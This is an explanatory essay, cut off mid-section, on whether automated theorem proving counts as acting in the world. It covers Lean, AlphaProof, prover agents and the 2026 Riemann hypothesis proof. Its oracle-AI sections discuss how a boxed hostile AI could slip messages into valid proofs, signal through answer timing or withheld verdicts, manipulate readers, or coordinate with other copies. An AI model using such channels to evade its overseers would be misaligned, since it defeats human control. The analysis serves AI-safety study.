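# Is automated proof search a form of acting in the world?

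## How machines search for formal proofs

Automated proof search uses computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s. Mathematicians use it to settle or confirm theorems, and engineers use it to show that software meets its specification. In most current systems, one program searches for a proof and a second, much simpler program checks the result.

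A formal proof is written so exactly that a program can check every step. It spells out the steps that a journal proof leaves to a trained reader with phrases like "by a similar argument". People and machines write formal statements and proofs in a proof assistant, which is software that also checks them. The best known are Isabelle, Rocq (until recently called Coq) and Lean. Much recent AI work uses Lean, partly because of Mathlib, a shared library that held over two million lines of formalized mathematics by 2025, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

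### Why a small checker is enough

Finding a proof can take a great deal of ingenuity, but checking a formal proof only requires applying a few rules. Proof assistants exploit this difference by putting the rules into a kernel, the small part of the system that decides whether a finished proof is valid. The rest of the system can then be large and contain bugs. This design goes back to LCF, a family of systems developed at Stanford and Edinburgh in the 1970s. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for programmers who want to write their own checker for Lean, invokes the de Bruijn criterion, the principle that one can believe a proof by relying on the kernel alone, ignoring possible bugs in the search. Lean's kernel is written in C++, and other programmers have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself.

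Machine checking lets people accept a proof that nobody has read. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean's kernel had rechecked all 175,187 modules within hours, with no rejections, and that an independent kernel written in Rust accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result.

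The kernel's check can't show that the kernel is free of bugs or that the formal statement means what people think it means. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a given formula, but a human has to judge whether that formula correctly expresses the intended theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities could point to a statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted.

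### One theorem, from statement to proof object

A much smaller theorem shows the whole process: for every natural number n, 0 + n = n. It looks too obvious to need a proof, and its mirror image, n + 0 = n, nearly is. Lean builds the natural numbers from zero and a successor operation, written `succ n` or `n + 1`, and defines addition by recursion on the second number. Adding zero to m gives m, and adding the successor of n to m gives the successor of m + n. So n + 0 = n holds directly by definition. But in 0 + n the second number is an unknown, and neither half of the definition applies to it. As the tutorial chapter Lean's *Inductive Types* explains, the proof needs induction:

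```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with  -- one goal becomes two
  | zero => rfl     -- closes the first goal
  | succ k ih =>    -- closes the second goal
    rw [Nat.add_succ, ih]
```

The first line is the statement. It gives the theorem a name, introduces a natural number `n`, and puts the claim after the colon. The word `by` announces that tactics follow. A tactic is a command that runs a program to build part of a proof or to break a goal into smaller goals. Here the tactic `induction` replaces the original goal with two new ones, which Lean displays roughly like this:

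```
⊢ 0 + 0 = 0

k : Nat
ih : 0 + k = k
⊢ 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1
```

The symbol `⊢` marks what remains to be proved, and the lines above it list what the prover may assume. Jay (2024), in *Explain induction in baby-steps*, asked on Lean's forum why one goal had turned into two. Mario Carneiro, who has written a detailed account of Lean's logic, answered that every natural number comes from zero by finitely many successor steps. To show that every number has a property, it is therefore enough to prove that zero has it and that the successor of any number with the property has it too.

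The tactic `rfl` closes the first goal because Lean computes both sides to the same number. For the second, `rw` rewrites the goal twice. It first uses the library fact `Nat.add_succ` to turn 0 + (k + 1) into (0 + k) + 1, then uses the assumption `ih` (the "induction hypothesis") to turn 0 + k into k. Both sides are now k + 1, so Lean closes the goal.

Tactics are ordinary programs, and some are short. *A Metaprogramming Framework for Formal Verification* (Ebner, Ullrich and colleagues, 2017) includes the code of one called `assumption`, which goes through the available assumptions one by one, uses the first that matches the goal, and fails if none does. Lean runs tactics during elaboration, the stage that turns the written text into a full proof, along with any other code in the file that is due to run then.

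What comes out of elaboration is a proof object, or proof term, and this is what the kernel checks. The tactic script never reaches the kernel. One can also write a proof term by hand, and for this theorem it is short:

```lean
theorem zero_plus' (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n :=
  Nat.recOn (motive := fun m => 0 + m = m) n
    rfl
    (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih)
```

The term that Lean assembles from the tactic script is wordier but has the same structure. The university lecture *Introduction to Lean* points out that such terms refer to lemmas by name instead of copying out their proofs, which helps keep a very large library manageable.

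Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as a term of that type. "7 is a natural number" and "this term is a proof of 0 + n = n" are therefore the same sort of claim, and the kernel checks both by working out the type of the term. `Nat.recOn` is the induction principle, and `motive` is the property to be proved, here 0 + m = m. The principle requires a proof for zero and a function that turns a proof for any k into a proof for k + 1. For zero, the kernel computes 0 + 0, gets 0, and accepts `rfl`. In the function, `ih` is a proof of 0 + k = k, and `congrArg Nat.succ` applies "successor" to both sides, which gives (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1. By the definition of addition, (0 + k) + 1 is the same as 0 + (k + 1), so the types match. If the last line were just `ih`, its type would be 0 + k = k instead of the required 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, and the kernel would reject the proof.

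The result of this check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the term, or on how many failed attempts came before it. So, according to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic can at worst cause a confusing error message, never an incorrect proof. That assurance covers the truth of theorems, but not what else a program might do while it runs.

### Three kinds of prover

Classical automated provers, of which Vampire is a leading example, work from inference rules that people wrote in advance. *The Vampire Diary* (2025), an overview by Vampire's developers, reports that Vampire proved more problems than any other system in every division of a recent world championship for such provers. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) describes how, once a user gives it a problem, Vampire runs without interaction until it classifies the input as a theorem or a non-theorem or reaches a resource limit. Some configurations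 can also give up.

Vampire works by refutation. It assumes that the conjecture is false, adds this assumption to the known facts, and keeps deriving consequences and discarding redundant ones until it reaches a contradiction. For the second goal from the example, the known facts are 0 + k = k and the rule x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, and the denial of the goal is 0 + (k + 1) ≠ k + 1. Rewriting with the rule gives (0 + k) + 1 ≠ k + 1, and rewriting with the first fact gives k + 1 ≠ k + 1, a contradiction that proves the goal. Real problems produce enormous numbers of consequences, most of them useless, so much of the skill is in choosing which to derive next. Vampire has about 200 inference rules, and its code is far too large to serve as a kernel. *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026) therefore takes a core set of those rules and rebuilds each step of a Vampire proof in Lean, so that users can rely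 on Lean's check instead of trusting Vampire.

Trained models are neural networks that have learned from many examples which proof steps tend to work. Some search one tactic at a time, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. The system builds a tree in which each node is a proof state (the goals still open, with their assumptions) and each branch is a tactic. At the edge of the tree, the network generates several candidate tactics, Lean runs them, and the ones that work create new nodes. A tactic like `induction` leads to a special node that counts as solved only when all its subgoals are. Other models write an entire proof at once, and Lean accepts or rejects it as a whole. *Aristotle* (2025) uses informal reasoning to draft lemmas in ordinary mathematical language, then formalizes them and searches for Lean proofs. It reached gold-medal level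 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) compiles results for a group of small models on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems. Neither writing complete proofs nor tree search has a clear lead. One model solved 48.8% of the problems when it could write 64 complete proofs for each, and 55.0% when it ran a tree search with a budget of 3,200. A different model solved 56.7% with 64 complete proofs per problem and no tree search. The budgets count different things, so we can't tell from these numbers which method makes better use of a given amount of computing.

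The newest kind of prover is a general language-model agent that works on a computer with Lean installed, typically through a shell, the text interface for running programs and managing files. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) starts from Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and adds a set of Lean tools, including a search engine for library theorems. One reason for this choice was that a coding agent can already handle both the proof and the many chores around it. In *AIProver* (2026), a host agent plans, splits up hard problems, delegates to a specialized prover and judges the results. The prover works in sessions of up to 100 turns, in which it writes a Lean file, compiles it, searches Mathlib, reads the open goals and repairs what failed. A step for an agent in a shell can be any command the machine accepts, whereas a step in Vampire applies an inference rule and a step in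 AlphaProof's search applies a tactic.

### Propose, check, retry

All systems that work with Lean while they search share a loop, described in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). They observe the proof state, generate a tactic or a proof term, and use the checker to find out whether it helped. Suppose a model first proposes `rfl` for 0 + n = n. Lean rejects this because 0 + n doesn't reduce to n by definition. A tree search drops that branch and tries another tactic, while an agent reads the error message and edits the file. Either may try `induction` next. Wrong guesses waste only time and computing power, since only a proof that passes the checker counts.

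The same verdict can train the model. In reinforcement learning, a method that makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward, the simplest reward for a prover is 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails. Kim and Yun use a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model makes several attempts at one theorem and training compares them with each other:

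advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If one of four attempts passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to make text like the successful proof more probable and text like the failures less probable. If all four attempts fail, each reward equals the mean and the comparison provides no training signal, which is an obstacle on hard theorems.

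Kim and Yun tried to use more of the information in failed proofs. Lean reports where the first error occurs, so they scored the tactics before that point differently from the ones after it. A proof of the running example that sets up the induction correctly and then fails in the second case would get some credit for its opening. With 64 attempts per problem, this scoring raised the model's result on MiniF2F from 56.7% to 59.2%. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level problems, the same model improved with 32 attempts per problem but not with 64.

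When an agent proves 0 + n = n, it may pick `induction` over `rfl`, run the tactic's code on a processor, and save a file for Lean to compile. If the attempt is used in training, it also changes the weights of a model that other people may later use. The kernel checks only the resulting proof term, which is a few lines long. Which parts of this process, if any, are acting in the world?

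## The claim that a theorem prover only gives answers

According to the answers-only claim, no part of automated proof search is a form of acting in the world. On this view, running tactics, saving files and using a processor are only means of producing an answer, and the answer is all that anyone outside the prover receives. The claim also holds that a theorem prover can be novel only in the proofs it outputs, never in what it does to the world.

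The claim matters because people want a prover to find proofs that no mathematician would have thought of, without unexpected effects on the computer it runs on or the people who use it. If the claim is true, they can make a prover as inventive as possible and worry only about the text it produces, which a kernel will check anyway.

### Machines that only answer questions

The claim comes from an older debate about how to get useful work from an AI system that nobody fully trusts. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an Oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This design is attractive because people who can't yet give a very capable system the right goals might still be able to use it if it can only reply.

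A system that only gives answers can still affect the world through the people who read them. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) quotes a passage in which the three philosophers argue that good intentions don't protect the reader. An oracle could offer a generous person an end to war and disease, and persuade them that giving it more power is the moral choice. Most of the remedies that Sarma and Hay collect limit what the oracle can learn or transmit. Its owners could isolate it physically, run it inside a simulated world, restrict it to "yes" and "no", or reset it after every question so that it can't manipulate a user over many conversations.

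Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes several "castes" of AI, including oracles. Katja Grace summarizes them in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), written for an online reading group. A genie carries out a command, then waits for another. A sovereign pursues long-range objectives on its own. A tool has no goals, and an oracle can be either a tool or an agent that can act only through its answers. So knowing that a system only outputs answers doesn't tell us whether it is a tool or an agent. Bostrom also argues that each caste could more or less imitate the others. For example, someone could ask an oracle for a blueprint and build the machine, with roughly the same result as having a genie build it.

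Mathematics looks like the best case for an oracle. Bostrom gives the pocket calculator as an example of an existing oracle that is superhuman but very narrow. Sarma and Hay treat computer algebra systems, which calculate things like derivatives and integrals, as primitive oracles for mathematics, and they want to connect these systems to proof assistants. They worry that a more general AI could exploit flaws in a computer algebra component to give users answers that are hard to verify. Formal proofs largely address that worry because users can check them by running the proof assistant's kernel, whereas they would have to decide whether to trust an oracle's advice on economic policy.

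### The provability oracle

The most restricted oracle in this literature appears in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. The page is a dialogue written mainly by Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI. In the dialogue, Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm, and Alice keeps restricting the design further.

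Bob first argues that a question-answering AI is safe only if its builders have given it the goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, and that this goal is hard to formalize. Alice replies that the right physical setup would keep people safe even if the AI turned against them. From then on, they discuss how to confine a hostile and very intelligent system.

Alice first proposes putting the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link to send answers to Earth. Bob points out that the AI's computing changes the flow of electrons in the transistors, which affects the radio waves leaving the chamber. Alice then puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware or the layers, so it would have no way to learn which of its computations affect the radio signal. Bob objects that it can still manipulate the humans who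 read its answers. Alice proposes not telling it about humans, and Bob answers that it might deduce a lot from its own code.

So Alice cuts the answer to a few bits. Bob points out that if the AI can choose when to reply, the timing carries information too. Suppose it may answer "yes" at any second within ten minutes, or stay silent. That gives 601 distinguishable outcomes, or about 9.2 bits, where the designers meant to allow one bit. Alice therefore fixes the time of the answer.

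Bob wonders what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would be better for getting the world safely through the development of AI. Bob thinks this is still too dangerous, because the AI could choose the answer that makes a hostile successor more likely, and it might be able to coordinate with that successor without communicating with it.

In Alice's last design, the AI no longer answers policy questions. It outputs proofs of predetermined theorems in ZF (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics). The proofs go into a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this complete system might work, "but unfortunately it's now useless."

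When Alice asks about policies, the AI picks the answer and nobody can check the choice, whereas a verifier answers her theorem question and outputs a 1 only if it receives a valid proof. The AI can then no longer make the answer mean whatever suits it. Both questions can have one-bit answers, so the size of the answer can't be what changed Bob's mind. Few questions outside mathematics and computer science can be checked this way, which is why theorem proving is such a strong example for anyone who believes in pure answerers.

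Alice protests that the machine could tell them whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, and that it could advance mathematics beyond what humans would manage in two hundred years. Bob doesn't dispute the second point, but says that the box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead and MIRI's own ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because its researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want. Most of their work is thinking up the theorems. Alice then asks whether the AI could suggest theorems itself. This alarms Bob again, since a machine that proposes the outline of a framework for AI has a lot of room to influence how people build the next one.

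### The argument in four premises

Alice's final design suggests a general argument about theorem provers:

1. People fix the theorem before the search begins.
2. Only a checked proof, or a verdict on one, leaves the system.
3. Whether the proof is valid doesn't depend on how the system found it.
4. The search has no effect on the world except through that output.

Therefore, anything novel about the system is confined to its answers.

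The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. The requirement to fix the theorem closes the channel that worried Bob at the end, and people can enforce it in practice. When the Lean and Mathlib communities verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they wrote a separate file that isolated the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that the 17-million-line library proved exactly that statement. This matters because a library that large could easily contain a theorem with the right name but a subtly different meaning.

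The communities also came close to satisfying the second premise. They ran the final checks on an export of the proof that contained only data and no executable code, so that nothing malicious in the Lean source could reach the checkers. The third premise is the best supported of the four, since the kernel receives only the finished proof term. But it depends on the checker being sound, and a powerful search might come across a bug in the checker instead of a proof.

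The argument depends mainly on premise 4. The other three premises concern the theorem, the output and the check, and all of them could be true of a prover that deleted its user's files while it searched. Wikipedia's article *Instrumental convergence* describes a more extreme case, in which a computer whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis tries to turn the whole Earth into a bigger computer to improve its chances. Even if people had fixed the statement in advance and the machine emitted a single proof that a perfect kernel accepted, a catastrophe would still have happened during the search.

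Premise 4 doesn't follow from the fact that the system was only asked to answer. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the goal of answering questions gives rise to subgoals, such as acquiring information and choosing efficient ways to solve problems. This seems a poor description of a calculator, but a better one of an agent that decides for itself which programs to run next. Two more mundane facts also count against the premise. Lean files can run arbitrary code during elaboration, and developers train and run provers on real computers.

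Taken literally, premise 4 is false of every computer, because a running machine uses power and gives off heat. Supporters of the answers-only claim can reasonably set these by-products aside, since every computation has them. But Bob's remark about radio waves is a reminder that they are harmless only while nothing can use them.

The engineering in the dialogue supports premise 4. Alice needs the Moon, the simulations, the fixed timing and the thermite to make sure that the search affects nothing except the verdict. Her last measure, restricting the questions to theorems, limits what the verdict can mean but doesn't contain the search. Someone who applies the answers-only claim to an ordinary prover, running on a laptop or in a data center, keeps this restriction but drops most of the other measures. An ordinary prover may not need them, but that requires a separate argument, because it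 doesn't follow from the nature of proof.

### How much an answer can carry

Premise 2 allows either a proof or a verdict to leave the system, and a proof can carry far more information. A verdict at a fixed time has two possible values, so n verdicts carry at most n bits. The Riemann hypothesis proof now has a shortened version of 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein (2026) also checked in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. At about 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, that is roughly 24 million bits.

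| What leaves the system | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|
| One verdict at a fixed time | 1 |
| One "yes" at any second within ten minutes, or silence | about 9.2 |
| 100 verdicts at fixed times | 100 |
| A proof of 76,000 lines | about 24 million |
| A proof of 17 million lines | about 5.4 billion |

The figures for proofs are upper limits on how much a prover could transmit by choosing one text over another. Most strings of characters aren't valid proofs, so the real capacity is much smaller. It is still considerable, because a prover can choose the names of lemmas, their order, and often the whole line of argument. If each line of the shorter proof allowed just one free choice between two alternatives, the prover could encode 76,000 bits, or about 9,500 characters, which is several pages of ordinary text, in a proof that every kernel would accept.

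Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), which anticipates much of the Arbital dialogue. He imagines a hostile genie in a bottle whose messages must pass through a filter. If the filter lets through any valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the genie can send one that also encodes a threat. Christiano therefore has the filter report only whether the genie found a proof, always after exactly ten minutes.

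Even this tiny channel can deliver a complete proof to someone who asks enough questions. The owner asks one genie for a proof of length 1, a fresh genie for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0 or, failing that, with 1, and continues digit by digit. A more efficient version needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. The owner narrows down the length, adds random constraints until only one of the proofs the genies could find still fits, and then lets that proof through. Although the proof is long, none of the genies has any say in which one comes out if they all answer honestly.

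The scheme cannot guarantee honest verdicts. A sound checker stops a prover from forging a 1, since only a valid proof produces one, but the prover can still choose a 0 by withholding a proof it has found. Suppose people submit ten theorems and the prover can prove six of them. It can set each of those six verdicts to 0 or 1, which gives it 64 possible patterns, or six bits. The other four verdicts will be 0 whatever it does. An observer cannot tell whether a 0 means that the prover withheld a proof, failed to find one, or was given a theorem that has no proof.

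Christiano tried to solve this with incentives. The owner frees a genie that delivers a proof and destroys one that doesn't, and each genie cares about its own release more than anything else. A commenter replied that the genies might all adopt the same plan, such as steering towards the first proof in alphabetical order that contains a harmful message. Each would answer "no" whenever a "yes" led away from that proof. They wouldn't need to communicate, because similar minds in the same situation might arrive at the same plan. Christiano at first insisted that no genie would sacrifice itself for the others, but later added a note to the post saying that the scheme doesn't work at all.

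This objection assumes a prover with preferences about the future and a great deal of insight into its own situation, and Vampire has neither. But the answers-only claim is supposed to hold for any theorem prover, however capable. Limiting a sufficiently capable prover's output to a 0 or a 1 doesn't settle who decides which one it outputs.

### What the Riemann hypothesis does to "useless"

The example that Alice and Christiano both chose is no longer hypothetical. Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records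 that in September OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with the results fully formulated in Lean.

In the everyday sense, then, "useless" was wrong, but Bob meant only that the machine couldn't save the world from other, more dangerous AIs. He says explicitly that it might put parts of mathematics decades ahead. Arbital's *Oracle* likewise says that people might be able to build such a system safely, but that the site's contributors couldn't see how to use it to save the world. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute that, but it does show that Alice was right to expect a lot from theorems that people had stated in advance, since the hypothesis dates from 1859.

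It is less clear how much of that value would have survived Alice's thermite. A bare 1 would have been worth having, because a trustworthy verdict would turn the many results in number theory that begin "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" into theorems. But mathematicians usually also want new ideas from a proof, and Alice's verifier would destroy those. When a reader of Christiano's post asked what a proof would offer beyond assuming the hypothesis, others answered that proving something so hard normally requires new and more general ideas. One of their examples was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which made great progress on a broader conjecture about modularity.

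For now, mathematicians have something between a bare answer and a proof they can understand. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres notes that the checks establish the theorem without explaining the proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. Rubinstein has started a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. Its second draft, dated two days after the release, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. So mathematicians know that the theorem is true, much as they would if the prover had output only a 1, but they also have a text to study. The text is useful to them because it carries a lot of information, which also makes it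 a wide channel.

A verdict-only machine might also be useful outside pure mathematics. A comment on the Arbital dialogue points out that the provability oracle is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. People can translate many practical problems into such formulas, including scheduling and circuit design. They could recover a full solution one digit at a time, starting by asking whether any solution begins with 1. A schedule with 10,000 yes-or-no choices would take about 10,000 verdicts. So "useless" seems too strong even for the sealed machine, but the more use people get from it, the more information it sends out.

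According to *Quanta Magazine*, as Torres relates, the November proof took months of repeated work with Claude under Alpöge's expert guidance. A mathematician read intermediate results and decided what to try next, so a great deal passed between the system and the world before anyone had a proof to check. The statement was fixed in advance, and the kernel's check was as reliable as Alice could have wished. But someone who wants to call this a case of only giving answers must either count all those exchanges as answers too or treat them as part of the search, in which case the search had effects of its own.

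## Search steps as actions in reinforcement learning and decision theory

Reinforcement-learning researchers describe a prover as an agent that chooses actions. One could argue from this description, against the answers-only claim, that search consists of choosing and trying actions, so a system that searches is acting and not only answering. The argument would apply to every prover that fits the description, even one sealed in Alice's chamber on the Moon. Whether it works depends on what researchers mean by "action".

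### The reinforcement-learning model

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. A state is a situation the agent can be in, and an action is anything it can choose there. A transition function gives the state that follows, and a reward function gives the choice a numerical score. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward.

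Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, an open system that largely follows AlphaProof's method, apply this model to Lean. The running example fits it as follows:

| Part of the model | In proof search | For 0 + n = n |
|---|---|---|
| State | The open goals, with their assumptions | `⊢ 0 + n = n` |
| Action | A tactic | `induction n` |
| Transition | Lean runs the tactic and returns new goals | One goal for zero, one for k + 1 |
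| Reward | Minus the depth of the finished proof tree | −2 |

The proof tree has depth 2 because `induction` is at the top, with `rfl` and `rw` side by side below it. This kind of negative reward favors short proofs. Unlike in the textbook model, a single action can lead to several next states, and the prover has to deal with all of them.

Kim and Yun set up the same task differently. Their state is the text of the proof so far, and a transition appends the chosen tactic to it. Lean's response affects the reward but not the next state. Suppose a prover tries `rfl` on 0 + n = n, which fails. In Kim and Yun's model, the state changes because the text is now one tactic longer. In NanoProof, Lean reports an error, the search discards the tactic, and no new state appears. A processor could do much the same work in both cases, so whether the failed `rfl` changed the state depends on how the researchers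 defined the model.

They are similarly free to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise counting a robot's motors and sensors as part of its environment, because the agent is only the part that chooses actions. By that convention, Lean is the environment of AlphaProof's neural network, even though both are parts of one prover. "Acting on the environment" can therefore mean that one component of a program passes text to another.

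### Searching a very large tree

If a prover considers 10 candidate tactics at each of 6 steps, there are a million possible sequences. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) describes a search that generates 32 tactics for each state it expands. That gives about 1.07 billion sequences over six steps, and the search may go as deep as 100 steps. But it can expand only 100 states per attempt, so it runs at most 3,200 tactics.

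A learned policy makes this possible by concentrating on tactics that have worked in similar states. If it narrows 10 candidates to 3 at every step, a million six-step sequences become 729. A value estimate, which predicts how far a state is from a finished proof, cuts the number further. After three steps there are 27 states, and if the search keeps only the 5 most promising, 135 complete sequences remain. But the search may drop the only route to a proof.

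Search programs therefore have to divide their effort between branches that look good and branches they have barely tried. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, use a standard formula for this:

score of a branch = its average reward + √2 × √(ln(visits to its parent) ÷ visits to the branch)

Suppose the search has visited a state 12 times, going 10 times down a branch with an average reward of 0.6 and twice down one with an average of 0.4. The scores are about 1.30 and 1.98, so the search next tries the second branch, which scores higher despite its lower average because it has been tried less often. This family of methods is called Monte Carlo tree search. The nodes in Vamshi and Yang's tree are steps of a plan in ordinary language rather than formal proof states, so an "action" adds a sentence to a plan. Lean contributes only a count of how many complete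 proofs written from the plan compile.

Splitting a goal also saves work. If `induction` produces two independent goals that each need three more steps, the prover can search 1,000 sequences for each goal instead of a million combined sequences. It then has to estimate the value of a state that consists of two goals. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an open framework modeled on AlphaProof that subtracts one for each tactic and values a state by its hardest remaining goal. Suppose the successor case of the running example takes two separate rewrites. The zero case has a value of −1 and the successor case −2, so the state containing both has a value of −2, and `induction` itself brings the total to −3. Combining the rewrites into a single `rw` improves the total to −2, although Lean does the same rewriting.

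Training a prover on this measure favors packing more into each step. Wang and colleagues found that, as training went on, their prover's proofs needed fewer top-level tactics, but each tactic contained more operations and more calls to automated solvers. They attribute part of the change to better planning, since the prover also learned to set up useful intermediate claims. But computation didn't fall in proportion to the number of actions, so that number is a poor guide to how much a prover does.

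### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is the best-known prover built on this model. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, November 2025). AlphaProof combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had earlier learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play.

In AlphaProof's tree search, described earlier, the network proposes tactics for Lean to run and estimates how much work remains at each state. A goal that splits into parts is solved only when every part is solved. DeepMind had to adapt AlphaZero to a task without an opponent. A chess program searches again after each of its opponent's moves, but AlphaProof runs a single search for each theorem, so it needs a way to recover if the first few tactics it tries at a state are poor. The network therefore generates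 more new tactics at a state the more often the search returns to it.

People have written far too few formal proofs to train such a system. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes using a Gemini model to translate about a million informal problems into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, roughly 80 per informal problem, according to a Nature Asia press release on the *Nature* paper (2025). A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean can check either result. Training on each verified proof makes the network more likely to choose the tactics in it.

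AlphaProof kept training during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It generated variations of a contest problem, trained on the proofs it found for them, and repeated this until it could solve the original. For a theorem like 0 + n = n, a variation might be 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1.

People first translated the six contest problems into formal language. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one below the threshold for gold. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each, whereas the systems took up to three days on some problems.

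Every tactic that AlphaProof tried was an action in the technical sense, but most had no lasting effect once the search dropped their branch. Training changed the system itself by updating the network's weights, and these changes persisted after each search, but a weight update isn't an action in the model. So whether an event counts as an action in this sense doesn't depend on whether it has a lasting effect.

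### From tactics to general agents

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system that includes AlphaProof as a component. The system gives a general language model a Lean file with a theorem and a gap where the proof should be. Users mark the parts the model may change. The model edits those parts, compiles the file, reads the errors and tries again. It can also send a smaller goal to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. In the fullest version, several such agents share a pool of partial proofs, which other models rank by how promising they look.

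One of its successes was a problem of Paul Erdős about adding numbers with only 0s and 1s in base 3 to numbers with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The question was whether the sums make up a positive share of the whole numbers, under a precise definition of "share". The agent decided that the answer was no, sketched a proof and sent the unproved goals to AlphaProof. After ten minutes, one goal remained. The agent broke it into simpler lemmas and called AlphaProof again, and AlphaProof finished the proof in under three minutes. Each call was one step for the agent but contained a complete tree search with a great many actions of its own.

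The full version solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler designs on those 9 Erdős problems. A basic agent that only alternated between writing and compiling also solved all 9, though at higher cost on the hardest, while AlphaProof's tree search on its own solved none.

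General agents have since done much better on the integer sequences. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave language models the same 492 conjectures, a command shell, a text editor and a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 of them (30%), and a second checking tool confirmed 144 of these results. A shell suits such problems because the agent can write a program to look for counterexamples before attempting a proof. One refuted conjecture, about the size of a sequence's terms, fails at n = 550,172, which is too large to find by hand.

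The comparison with AlphaProof Nexus doesn't show how much the shell contributed, because Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model that Nexus used, and the two setups differed in many other ways. Most of the conjectures had also probably received little attention. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 harder Erdős problems, which Bloom had selected for their mathematical interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. Epoch AI (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by late October. The integer-sequence results do establish that a strong prover no longer needs a special list of moves and can be a general model that chooses which programs to run.

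### Computation as a choice with a price

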